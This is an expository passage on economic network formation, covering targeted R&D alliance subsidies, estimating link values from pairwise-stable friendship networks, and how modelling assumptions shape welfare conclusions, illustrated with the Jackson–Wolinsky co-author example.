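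Hsieh, König and Liu (2025), in *Endogenous Technology Spillovers in R&D Collaboration Networks*, estimate a model with both kinds of effect. They find that subsidies aimed at particular alliances can raise welfare by up to five times their cost, and can do more than a uniform subsidy. This suggests that firms pass up some very worthwhile alliances. The return on a subsidy does not measure how inefficient the whole network is, because a $1 million subsidy that raises welfare by $5 million would still add very little in an industry worth $100 billion.

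Data on friendships usually include no prices or profits, so researchers have to infer the value of links from who is linked to whom. Menzel (2015), in *Strategic Network Formation with Many Agents*, assumes that the observed network is pairwise stable and estimates how the value of a link depends on two people's traits, how many contacts they have and whether they have a contact in common. Several networks can be stable under the same payoffs, so even perfect estimates of those payoffs may not predict which network would form after a policy change.

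The assumptions can also determine the measure of welfare. Menzel shows that if the value of a link depends only on fixed traits, such as age or gender, a person's expected gain from the network equals their expected number of contacts, so more links always count as better. Under that assumption, Jackson and Wolinsky's four co-authors would appear to do best when everyone works with everyone, but each of them earns 2.33 that way and 3 when they work in two separate pairs.
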